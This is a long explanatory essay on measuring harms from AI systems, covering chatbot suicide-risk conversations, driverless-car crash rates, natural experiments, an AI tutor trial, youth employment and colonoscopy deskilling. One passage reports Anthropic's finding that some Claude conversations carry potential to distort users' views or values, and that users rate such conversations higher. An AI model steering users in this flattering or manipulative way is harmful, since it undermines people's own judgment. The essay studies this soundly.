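Mengesha and colleagues based their main estimate on the number of weekly ChatGPT users, the American share of them (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic, instead of these counts. They calculated that the United States had about 34 million weekly chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

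These are counts of conversations, not people. Twelve million conversations could come from 12 million people who had one each, or from about 230,000 people who had one every week for a year.

To estimate harm, they multiplied these conversations by the share of replies that OpenAI considered undesirable when it tested its own models. They put this share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives an estimated harm of 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per exposure fell to a little over half its earlier level. The paper prints this division upside down but gives the right result. The classification is "mitigating", with a weight of 59%, compared with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

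The yearly totals hide a reversal. Filling in the months from the paper's figures, with steady growth between them, gives roughly this:

| Period | Conversations (millions) | Undesirable replies | Harmful conversations per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 60% | 200,000 |
| January–July 2025 | 5.5 | 60% | 470,000 |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 | 20% | 250,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 | 8% | 120,000 |

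On these assumptions, harm more than doubled and then fell below its 2024 level, even though far more people were using chatbots. The paper's statement that absolute harm is increasing is true of the yearly totals but not of late 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a spike followed by a reversal appears as a single trend under their method.

The whole improvement also depends on OpenAI's grading of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm as exposure multiplied by the share of undesirable replies, so harm per unit of exposure is just that share, which falls from 60% to about 33% regardless of the number of conversations. OpenAI measured the share on conversations it described as challenging, so applying it to ordinary ones probably overstates the harm. Mengesha and colleagues also assume that other companies' chatbots improved as much and at the same time. Many of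 the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, who often use companion services with quite different designs. Teenagers' risk could have risen while the average fell.

### Driverless cars, where somebody counts the miles

Driverless cars have a natural denominator in miles driven. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it reports 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

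Multiplying the injury rates by the miles driven gives about 182 crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. A list of incidents would contain at most 182 entries and would not show the crashes that did not happen. Subtracting expected from actual crashes, as is done for excess deaths, gives an excess of about −841.

The benchmark rate of injury crashes for human drivers is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a national average would be a poor basis for comparison with Waymo's cars. Waymo instead uses police records from the cities where it operates, leaves out freeways and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

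Waymo also has to allow for crashes that human drivers never report. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human crash rate to match. If it does this in the usual way, by dividing by 0.68, the uncorrected rate was about 2.56. Compared with that rate, Waymo's cars would have had 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82% fewer. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate that may not fit the cities where Waymo operates. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, where its advantage is even larger.

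An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), removed the driverless crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported, rather than adding unreported crashes by human drivers. The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged only 22% of them serious enough to report.

Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of those crashes over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of 4.06. After Teoh and colleagues excluded minor crashes, 64 remained, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% below the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75% below. Including minor crashes therefore makes the cars look more dangerous than human drivers instead of less, and the rate without them is a much fairer comparison.

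Judging which crashes people would report is subjective, but the agreement between two opposite corrections is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less. The evidence is weaker for injuries alone, because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people at risk is a real benefit to the population, but more robotaxi traffic could cancel it. Total injuries can rise despite a lower rate per mile if the cars add enough miles.

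Waymo largely avoids the denominator problem but its competitors do not, although Santoro calls driverless cars the one area of AI where the problem largely does not exist. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report crashes but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage and other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

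Mengesha and colleagues also apply their method to driverless cars, and the gap affects their result. They find 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimate that the industry's mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4, which they classify as "mitigating" with a weight of 91%. But on 16 June 2025, NHTSA introduced a minimum level of property damage for reporting less severe crashes. Because some minor crashes that companies had to report in 2024 were no longer reportable in late 2025, the bias does not cancel out when the two years are compared, and the change would lower the rate even if the cars drove no better.

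### Signs of distress in company logs

Only chatbot companies have usage records roughly comparable to records of miles driven. Their logs show how many people use a product and what those people write, so the companies can calculate rates that outsiders cannot.

OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, along with an estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, these shares amount to about 1.35 million and 630,000 people a week. Both numbers are large enough to justify making the product respond well to people in distress, whatever its cause.

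Neither number measures harm from ChatGPT. The 0.15% could appear if the chatbot had made those users suicidal, if it had no effect on them, or if it had talked an even larger number out of suicide. The share could also rise because people started trusting the chatbot with thoughts they used to keep to themselves. The log usually ends when the user closes the window, and a user who never returns may have died, recovered or switched to another chatbot.

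Rare signs are also hard to count accurately. Suppose that 500 in every million users really show signs of suicidal planning, and that OpenAI's detection system flags all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag about 1,500 people per million, or 0.15%, and two-thirds of them would be errors. A slightly stricter system could halve the published figure even if users' behavior stayed the same. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on such figures.

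Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for exchanges that might distort a user's view of reality, lead to value judgments that were not really the user's own, or prompt actions at odds with the user's values. The paper calls this disempowerment potential. It found severe potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, with higher rates in personal matters such as relationships. The prevalence rose over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential.

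The ratings suggest that a company cannot rely on customer satisfaction to detect the problem. But "potential" is a judgment about a text, so it does not establish whether harm followed. A user who asks Claude to write a message to an estranged brother may send it and regret it, or may never send it.

Anthropic's rate is not directly comparable with OpenAI's because Anthropic counts conversations, while OpenAI counts users in a week. If every user has 20 conversations a week and each conversation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a severe problem, about 2% of users will have at least one severe problem that week.

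Usage logs leave out people who do not use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. A company can compare heavy users with light ones, but people may use a chatbot more because they are already unwell. Someone who becomes too ill to type may also appear in the log as having simply reduced their use.

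### Who can study the logs

Drug and pollution researchers can often use data that governments require companies to report. Parikh and colleagues write that AI companies, by contrast, control the data researchers need to study their products. An outside researcher can read a company's published percentage but usually cannot check how it defined a sign of distress, test its detection system or recalculate the rate for teenagers.

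The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a national regulator obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. The European Commission designates these services, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Legislators wrote the act with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission treats the chatbot, or a part of it such as its web search, as one of these services. The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it does not specify how to analyse the data.

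Even full access to the logs would not show what happened to people afterwards. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a hospital can record when its staff use AI and then follow the patients. When patients diagnose themselves at home with a chatbot, linking that use to their health requires the AI company and health care providers to cooperate, and raises serious privacy questions. Lai and colleagues also reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to public information. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, all through surveys or one-off laboratory experiments.

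Surveys are the obvious way to include non-users. Parikh and colleagues want health surveys to ask about AI as routinely as they ask about diet and screen time. People often misjudge their own digital habits, so the researchers suggest checking the answers against data from respondents' phones. But the survey they use has 1,163 respondents, and if OpenAI's figure holds for chatbot users in general, only one or two of them would show signs of suicidal planning in a conversation in a given week.

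## Comparisons built on sudden changes in access to AI

Researchers can sometimes study a product's effects without knowing who used it. If access changed abruptly for one group but not another, they can compare outcomes for everyone in both groups, including people who never used the product. Neprash and colleagues used a similar approach to study ransomware attacks on hospitals. With AI, the sudden change could be a launch, an outage, a ban or a new version.

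The timing of the change must be unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a region's hospitals treat about 100 teenagers a month for self-harm, and as many as 120 in some months. If a company restricts its chatbot after a month with 120 cases, the next month's count will probably be closer to 100 anyway, so the restriction will appear to have prevented about 20 cases.

Researchers also need a comparison group that meets the parallel trends assumption. If the two groups' outcomes moved in parallel before access changed, the assumption is more plausible but not proven.

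### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

The closest precedent for a consumer technology is Facebook, which opened at Harvard in February 2004, then at other colleges in stages, and to the general public in September 2006. At first, users needed a college email address to join, so students at colleges without access were largely shut out.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, worked out when Facebook reached 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which used to list the colleges with access. They combined the dates with more than 430,000 responses to a health survey that colleges ran between 2000 and 2008. The survey asked students about symptoms such as hopelessness and exhaustion but not about social media. This was less of a problem because about 85% of students at colleges with access had a Facebook profile by September 2005.

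After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations (standard error 0.033), a small shift relative to the spread of students' scores. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this corresponds to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. At a college with 10,000 students, about 2,700 would be depressed instead of 2,500, and no counsellor could have identified which 200 were the additional cases.

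The two conditions hold reasonably well. Mental health did not diverge noticeably between the groups of colleges in the semesters before Facebook arrived. The estimate is still 0.077 if each group is allowed its own steady trend. An earlier experiment that paid people to stay off Facebook found a similar effect on depression (0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 in the college study), although it covered different people in a different period.

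The main threat to this comparison is that Facebook chose the order in which colleges got access, starting with elite universities and reaching community colleges late. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that students at the first colleges already had worse mental health than those at the last, by about as much as the estimated effect of Facebook. Difference-in-differences subtracts that initial gap, which works only if both groups would have changed by the same number of percentage points without Facebook. Suppose 30% of students at elite colleges and 20% elsewhere are depressed, and both rates then rise by a tenth of their starting value for reasons unrelated to Facebook. The rates reach 33% and 22%, so the method produces a false effect of 1 percentage point.

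Without the first group of colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059 (standard error 0.040) and is no longer statistically significant. It also loses significance without the last group. Braghieri and colleagues replied to Eckles, who has previously worked for Facebook, that the first group had the longest exposure and more students at risk, so leaving it out could make the average effect look too small. Eckles agreed that this was possible, but said the higher initial risk also gave more reason to doubt that the first group would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others. The smaller estimate's 95% confidence interval, about −0.02 to 0.14, includes the original 0.085, so the criticism makes the effect less certain but gives little reason to think it is zero.

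Harm that builds up over time can also distort these comparisons. Suppose Facebook worsens a college's mental health score by 1 point in the first year and by 3 points in total by the second. College A gets Facebook a year before college B. In the year that B's score worsens by 1 point, A's worsens by another 2. A researcher who uses A as the control group would conclude that Facebook improved mental health at B by 1 point. Braghieri and colleagues checked their result with newer methods that leave out such comparisons and found that the harm grew over the first few semesters, whereas the older method showed a fairly constant effect. Any study of AI tools that arrive in stages would need the same precaution, especially if the suspected harm is a gradual loss of skill.

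Braghieri and colleagues also estimate that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students from 2000 to 2019. This estimate is much less reliable than their main result because it assumes that the effect stayed constant over 15 years and did not accumulate with use. Their own evidence suggests that it did accumulate.

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people in most countries at once, so a comparable study of chatbots would have to use the dates on which universities, employers or hospitals introduced an AI tool. But many of their students, staff and patients would already have been using a chatbot of their own.

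### Outages

AI services fail often, and their operators usually publish the times of these failures. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI, cloud and other technology providers since the start of 2025. It includes 175 OpenAI disruptions that each lasted between one and 24 hours and together totaled 887 hours.

Wu used these outages to study automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when traders release new trading programs and what the programs do. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67% of normal. It was 66% of normal two days later and rebounded the day after that. Programs already in use kept trading as before, probably because traders rely on AI to write code but not to run it.

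Outages may not be random. A service can fail because unusually many people are using it, or because of a wider internet fault that would disrupt programmers anyway. Wu therefore checked other kinds of blockchain program and found that people kept releasing them at the normal rate, which is evidence against a general disruption. The result still depends on which outages are included. Releases of the programs under study fell to 68% of normal during hours with an OpenAI outage (95% confidence interval 48% to 94%), but were at 96% across the outages of all AI vendors (67% to 138%). This may be because programmers switch to another service when a less popular one fails.

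The same study contains a pattern that could mislead. When a borrower's collateral loses too much value, other traders can force its sale, which is called a liquidation. Wu had usable data on liquidations before, during and after 29 outages. Liquidations ran at 75% of the expected number during the outages, but at 22% three to six hours before the outages began. An outage cannot reduce activity before it happens, so the earlier drop must have another explanation, probably chance, since liquidations are rare and come in bursts. Looking for an effect where there should be none is called a placebo test.

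This research is about software and markets, not harm. Researchers could use outages to study some immediate harms. If a chatbot's bad advice sends people to hospital within hours, admissions should dip while the chatbot is down. But outages are poorly suited to studying harm that builds up slowly. If a year of daily conversations has made somebody depressed, that person will still be depressed during an outage of a few hours.

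The result can even be the opposite of the true effect. Smokers feel worse on a day without cigarettes, and a researcher who studied only that day might conclude that smoking is good for them. In the same way, people who use a companion chatbot may become distressed when it fails. Their distress would show that they depend on it, but not whether they would have been better off never starting.

To tell whether people merely depend on a technology or have been harmed by it, researchers need a measurement from before people had it. Suppose radiologists miss 10 tumours in every 100 before their hospital installs an AI program, 7 with the program, and 12 when it goes down. The program prevents 3 misses per 100, but the radiologists now miss 2 more than they used to when working alone. Without the earlier figure, researchers could only compare the outage with an ordinary day, and might mistake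 the difference of 5 for the program's benefit. Lai and colleagues include such baselines among their four basic requirements for measuring change from generative AI, and note that for many feared harms nobody collected them.

Lasting effects can also be good. Wu cites a study of customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. An outage study that measured only their speed would have found no effect of AI.

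### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

A ban can last longer than an outage and affects a whole country. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban's timing is good for research because the authority was not reacting to a change in how Italians worked or felt.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, the chance that an Italian user who listed an employer or other organisation would release a finished piece of software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the average of 2.4%. The drop had disappeared by later that week.

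The evidence for this fall is thin. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about a tenth to about nine-tenths. This is also the only statistically significant estimate of the 16 in the main results, which cover four measures of output, two groups of users and two periods. If the ban had no effect, 16 tests would produce about one such result by chance. Kreitmeir and Raschky did treat releases as their preferred measure, which partly answers this concern.

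Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper, and the simple loss of output it had reported did not hold in the larger sample. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used data on more than 36,000 programmers and found that the ban temporarily increased the quantity and quality of less experienced users' work, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks.

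Both versions of the study rely on a single ban in one country. A strike or holiday that affected only Italy that week would look like an effect of losing ChatGPT. Adding more Italian programmers would not help, because they would all have experienced the same event. In the ransomware study, such coincidences could average out across 74 attacks.

Many Italians also got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found increases in searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, a tool for browsing anonymously. These workarounds dilute any effect of the ban on national statistics. If one person in ten had been using ChatGPT and half of them found a way around the block, the ban would have cut off only 5% of the population. A national health statistic would move by a twentieth of the average effect on each person who lost access.

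The research on Italy measures productivity and attempts to evade the ban, so it provides no evidence on whether ChatGPT was harming Italians. The ban could in principle help answer that, since hospitals kept records throughout. But ChatGPT was only a few months old in the spring of 2023, and few people could have used it long enough to come to much harm.

### Changes to the product

Companies change chatbots far more often than governments ban them. Parikh and colleagues suggest treating a new safety filter or a new regulation as a natural experiment, an event that changes people's exposure without a researcher arranging it. When a new version is released, the same people are using the product, at least for the first few days, so differences between people who choose chatbots and people who avoid them matter less.

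One change researchers could study is the improvement OpenAI reported in ChatGPT's replies to users in distress between August and October 2025. If the earlier replies were causing many suicide attempts, attempts should have fallen. However, a change to ChatGPT reaches users everywhere at about the same time, so there is no similar group still on the old version to compare them with. Researchers could compare regions where many people use ChatGPT with regions where few do, but those regions also differ in other ways.

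Companies often make a product safer after publicity about harm, and the publicity may also change how parents, doctors and users behave. It can then be impossible to tell whether the new version or the news coverage caused a change in harm.

A limit on minors' use provides a better comparison group, because people just over the age limit keep their access. Suppose a company bars everyone under 18. Over the next year, hospital visits for self-harm among 16- and 17-year-olds fall from 400 to 380 per 100,000, while visits among 18- and 19-year-olds fall from 350 to 345. The estimated effect of the limit is 15 fewer visits per 100,000. A change in schools or in university admissions that affected only one of the age groups could bias this estimate.

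Some teenagers will lie about their age or move to another chatbot. If half of the barred users move to one that is equally harmful, the 15 fewer visits reflect only half the harm that chatbots were doing. The estimate is still right for a legislator who wants to know what such a limit achieves in practice.

Withdrawing a model raises the same problem as an outage, since some users may have become attached to it, but a permanent withdrawal gives researchers time to follow what happens. Distress that fades after a few weeks would suggest dependence, a lasting decline would suggest that the model had been helping, and a gradual improvement would suggest that it had been doing harm.

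Wu also looked at six occasions in 2026 when OpenAI or Anthropic gave customers more access or topped up their usage allowances. These are real product changes with exact dates, but the outcome was again the release of blockchain programs. The exact dates were not enough because the numbers were small, from 19 to 220 new programs in the three or four weeks around each announcement. Five of the six occasions also had no matched dates.

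### A randomised trial of an AI tutor

Most of these problems arise because someone had a reason for choosing who lost or gained access, and when. Assigning access at random removes that reason. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the University of Maryland planned in 2025 to offer an AI study assistant to all of its 40,000 students, and that its provost asked for a test first.

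Liu, Sweet and colleagues describe the trial in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. It involved 30 instructors and 2,379 students in the autumn semester. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then drew lots within each group to decide who would add the assistant to their course websites. Half of the instructors added it. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and used course materials that the instructor had selected.

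Where instructors taught the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. If grades follow a bell curve, a student in the middle of the class would drop to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Students also took part less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments, by 0.90 standard deviations in the same-course comparison. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

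But only about 15% of students with access opened the assistant even once, a finding in the paper that Bartanen (2026) highlights in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* About 40% of those students had a single session. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving them one, so "tutor" is a poor description of it for most classes.

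If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, the effect on each of them must have been roughly:

0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

That would move an average student below the first percentile, which is not believable for a tool that many students opened only once. The effect must therefore have arisen in some other way or be partly due to chance.

Instructors who offered an official AI tool may have given the impression that using AI was acceptable, which led their students to use ChatGPT more. Instructors may also have changed how they taught or graded. In either case, the trial would have measured a real effect of introducing the tool, but not of tutoring.

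Chance is also a serious possibility. The researchers assigned instructors rather than individual students, so the trial is effectively smaller than the count of 2,379 students suggests. Some instructors grade more harshly than others. If their average grades typically differ by 0.5 standard deviations, the gap between two random groups of 15 instructors will typically be about 0.18 standard deviations even when the assistant has no effect. Comparing instructors within the same course reduces some of this variation but leaves fewer instructors to compare.

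Bartanen considers the large negative effects implausible given how little students used the assistant. This is a persuasive objection to the claim that AI tutoring lowers grades, but less so to the narrower finding that offering this assistant in this way did not help. The provost needed to know the narrower finding before giving the assistant to everyone.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), by contrast, found that students learned more with AI tools that instructors had designed to fit their own courses. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 science and technology classes. The two results are compatible, because a tool that an instructor has built into a class is a different exposure from a link on a course page that most students ignore.

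### Delayed release and groups held back

A company that plans to release a product everywhere can release it in stages and choose the order at random. Facebook had to expand gradually because its servers could not handle everyone at once. If it had chosen colleges at random, every stage would have included a mix of community colleges and elite universities, and much of the argument over parallel trends would have been unnecessary.

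Access can be randomized by region or by individual user. Holding back a new feature from a random 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would create a comparison group of 9 million people, most of whom would notice nothing. But this comparison would miss effects that pass from one person to another, as Braghieri and colleagues point out about experiments that paid people to give up Facebook while their friends stayed on it. Participants in those experiments also knew that researchers were watching them. In one, the main sample was people who would accept $102 to stay off Facebook for a month, which presumably left out many of the most attached users.

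When a release is staggered by region, the comparison includes effects on friends, classmates and non-users. But the effective sample is much smaller, as with Maryland's 30 instructors. Regions also suit health research better, because hospitals and death registries already report by place. Using a random 1% of users would require someone to link company accounts to medical records.

*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) lists operational, reputational, legal and ethical reasons for companies to avoid both designs. A firm that wants to know the value of its call centre, for example, may be unwilling to block some customers from calling, because those customers would get worse service.

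The ethical version of this objection is that a control group goes without something useful. If an AI program catches cancers that doctors miss, patients in the regions that get it last may die. The objection is strong once there is good evidence that the program works. Before that, nobody knows which group is better off, and the regions that get it first may be worse off. Staggering a release is easiest to defend when the product can't reach everyone at once anyway, because choosing the order by lottery is at least as fair as starting with the richest customers.

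Others object that experiments treat people as test subjects without their consent. But a company that releases a product to everybody at once also exposes them to unknown risks, and it exposes more people and learns less than if it had held back a control group. This reply defends experiments on new features that the company intends to release regardless, but not deliberately giving people something it believes to be dangerous, or withholding a repair. Once OpenAI had a version of ChatGPT that responded better to suicidal users, keeping a million people on the old one to get a cleaner comparison would have been indefensible.

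Consent is also easier to obtain for some designs than for others. A university can tell students about a trial and let them ignore the tool, as most did in Maryland. Patients can't ignore an algorithm that their hospital uses to set the order of treatment, so a trial there needs approval and oversight from someone other than the vendor.

Companies object that delaying a release costs money and lets competitors get ahead. They may also worry that a trial will produce evidence for a lawsuit. The first objection applies mainly to long regional delays, since holding back 1% of users costs little revenue. The legal worry is harder to answer, because a company that never measures harm has less to disclose. A regulator could change that incentive by requiring a comparison group for major releases, or a large customer could insist on a test before buying, much as Maryland's provost did.

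Even a well-run trial may end too early to show long-term effects. Parikh and colleagues compare short experiments on AI to studying diet by measuring a single meal. Keeping a control group away from a feature for a semester is feasible, but over five years its members would find something similar elsewhere, and the company would replace the tested version many times.

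## Comparing groups that differ in exposure to AI

Most AI systems spread gradually, without a ban, a lottery or a clear launch date to separate people with access from people without it. To study such a system, researchers have to compare more exposed people with less exposed people, and the two groups usually differed before the AI arrived.

### Who ends up exposed

A difference in outcomes may come from selection, meaning that the people who were exposed already had a different risk. In the earlier example, teenagers prone to depression were more likely to use a chatbot. The difference may also come from reverse causation, in which the outcome leads to the exposure, as when a teenager who is already depressed turns to a chatbot for company. A survey taken on a single day cannot distinguish this from a chatbot causing depression.

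A cohort study records exposure first and then follows people to see who develops the outcome. If researchers leave out teenagers already diagnosed with depression, those cases can't explain a difference between users and non-users. But depression often builds up for months before it is diagnosed. A girl diagnosed in June may have started sleeping badly in February, before she began talking to a chatbot in March. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring mild symptoms at the start and checking whether the result holds without cases diagnosed in the first few months.

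Matching is a common way to deal with selection. For each exposed person, researchers look for an unexposed person of similar age, income and health. When there are too many characteristics to match one by one, researchers combine them into a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with those characteristics would be exposed. They then pair exposed and unexposed people with similar scores.

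Matching patients from before and after AI came into use cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes over the same period. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a study that compared colonoscopies from 2015–2019, before AI was common, with colonoscopies from 2022–2025. After matching, each group had more than 1.5 million patients, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*. Doctors found more precancerous growths in the later period, and fewer patients developed cancer between examinations. Even if the patients were closely matched, equipment, training and screening practice could also have changed and contributed to these results.

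Researchers can also describe the randomised trial that would answer their question and then imitate it with existing records, a method epidemiologists call target trial emulation. In the trial's protocol, they specify who can take part, what each group does, when follow-up starts and what counts as the outcome.

Researchers can easily miss harm to people who quit using an AI system unless they follow users from the day they start. Suppose 1,000 teenagers begin to use a chatbot daily. Within three months, 100 of them become depressed and quit, and 40 of the 900 who keep using it become depressed later in the year. Researchers who compare year-long users with non-users will find depression in 4% of the users. If the rate among non-users is 8%, the chatbot appears to protect teenagers. Following all 1,000 from the day they started, as a trial would, gives a rate of 14%. Imitating a trial does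 not make exposure random, so unrecorded differences between users and non-users can still bias the result.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, to study employment. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. The main measure of exposure describes occupations rather than individual workers, and is based on ratings produced with GPT-4 of how far a language model could take over each occupation's tasks. The researchers divided occupations into fifths by this measure and compared the two most exposed fifths with the other three.

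Between November 2022, when ChatGPT opened to the public, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations at the start, there would have been 110 if employment had kept pace with the less exposed occupations. There were 89:

1 − (89 ÷ 110) ≈ 0.19

Employment was 19% below the expected level, compared with 15% below in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

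Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, so the 19% doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Growth in the less exposed occupations made up most of the loss. Some people who would have become programmers presumably found other work, and the comparison counts each of them twice. Suppose two groups of occupations would each have 100 young workers without AI, and five would-be programmers become electricians instead. The exposed group then has 95 workers and the other has 105, which is a shortfall of 9.5% even though everybody has a job.

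Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the gap to hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Mass dismissals would have made departures more likely. Hiring fewer beginners is less likely to be recorded as harm than replacing workers with software, because it leaves no dismissed workers who know that something happened and may complain.

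A firm that used to hire 50 beginners a year might decide that AI can do some of the work and hire 40 instead. If 1,000 people applied, it would reject 960 of them rather than 950, so AI would account for about one rejection in a hundred. None of the 960 could tell whether they were among the ten who would otherwise have been hired, and the firm might not know either, so an incident list would have no case to record.

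Researchers dispute whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) accept that young workers in these fields are struggling but consider the attribution to AI flawed. They and several other researchers show that exposed and less exposed occupations were following different paths before ChatGPT, which casts doubt on the parallel trends assumption. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the same in their own data, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. They reply that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, so the later decline took them below it. This weakens the idea that firms were merely correcting a pandemic hiring boom, but it doesn't show that the exposed occupations would have kept that position without AI.

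Differences in education between occupations are the more serious problem. In the main regression, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates halved the difference to 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20-point fall to a 1-point rise.

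The larger estimate could partly reflect confounding if the market for new graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But the smaller estimate could be too low. AI may be particularly good at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case comparing occupations with equal education removes part of AI's effect. A similar gap appears among jobs that do not require a degree, which is evidence that education is not the whole explanation.

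There are two better reasons to suspect AI. First, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%, although a slump in demand for, say, software should have hurt them as well as younger workers. The comparison is imperfect, because a general hiring freeze also hits beginners hardest. Second, Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude separate uses that hand over a task from uses that help a person do it, and young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over was common but generally not where AI mainly helped. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

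SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. But the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present it as a description rather than an estimate of AI's effect. AI probably explains some of the gap, but the 19% figure is a poor measure of how much of it is due to AI.

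### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. If she becomes slightly worse at finding them, there is no record of the ones she misses. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and afterwards they switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

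| | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors used to the software's help become less motivated and less focused without it. They add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors who had already become less attentive from using it.

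Oddly, the last row of the table shows that even with the software on, doctors found adenomas slightly less often than they had before they got it. Lost skill could explain this if the software only partly made up for it. But the figures would be the same if the patients examined in early 2022 had fewer adenomas. In that case, nobody became less skilled, and the software raised detection by about three points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

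The mix of patients may well have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the later group without AI were younger, and younger people have far fewer adenomas. But the group also included more men, who have more adenomas than women. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the estimate. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the adjustment may have missed other differences.

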